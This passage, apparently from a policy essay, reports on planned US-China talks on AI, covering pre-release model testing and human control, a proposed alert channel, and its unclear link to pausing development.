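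Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports what Bessent said the Americans wanted from the next round, planned for a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen around 18 November. He expected the countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

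This agenda includes the least ambitious parts of Amodei's third step but no limit on development. The alert channel could eventually carry the warnings that Alaga and Schuett's scheme needs, so that a failed test in one country would lead to a pause in both, but for now an alert would not trigger a pause. Just before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
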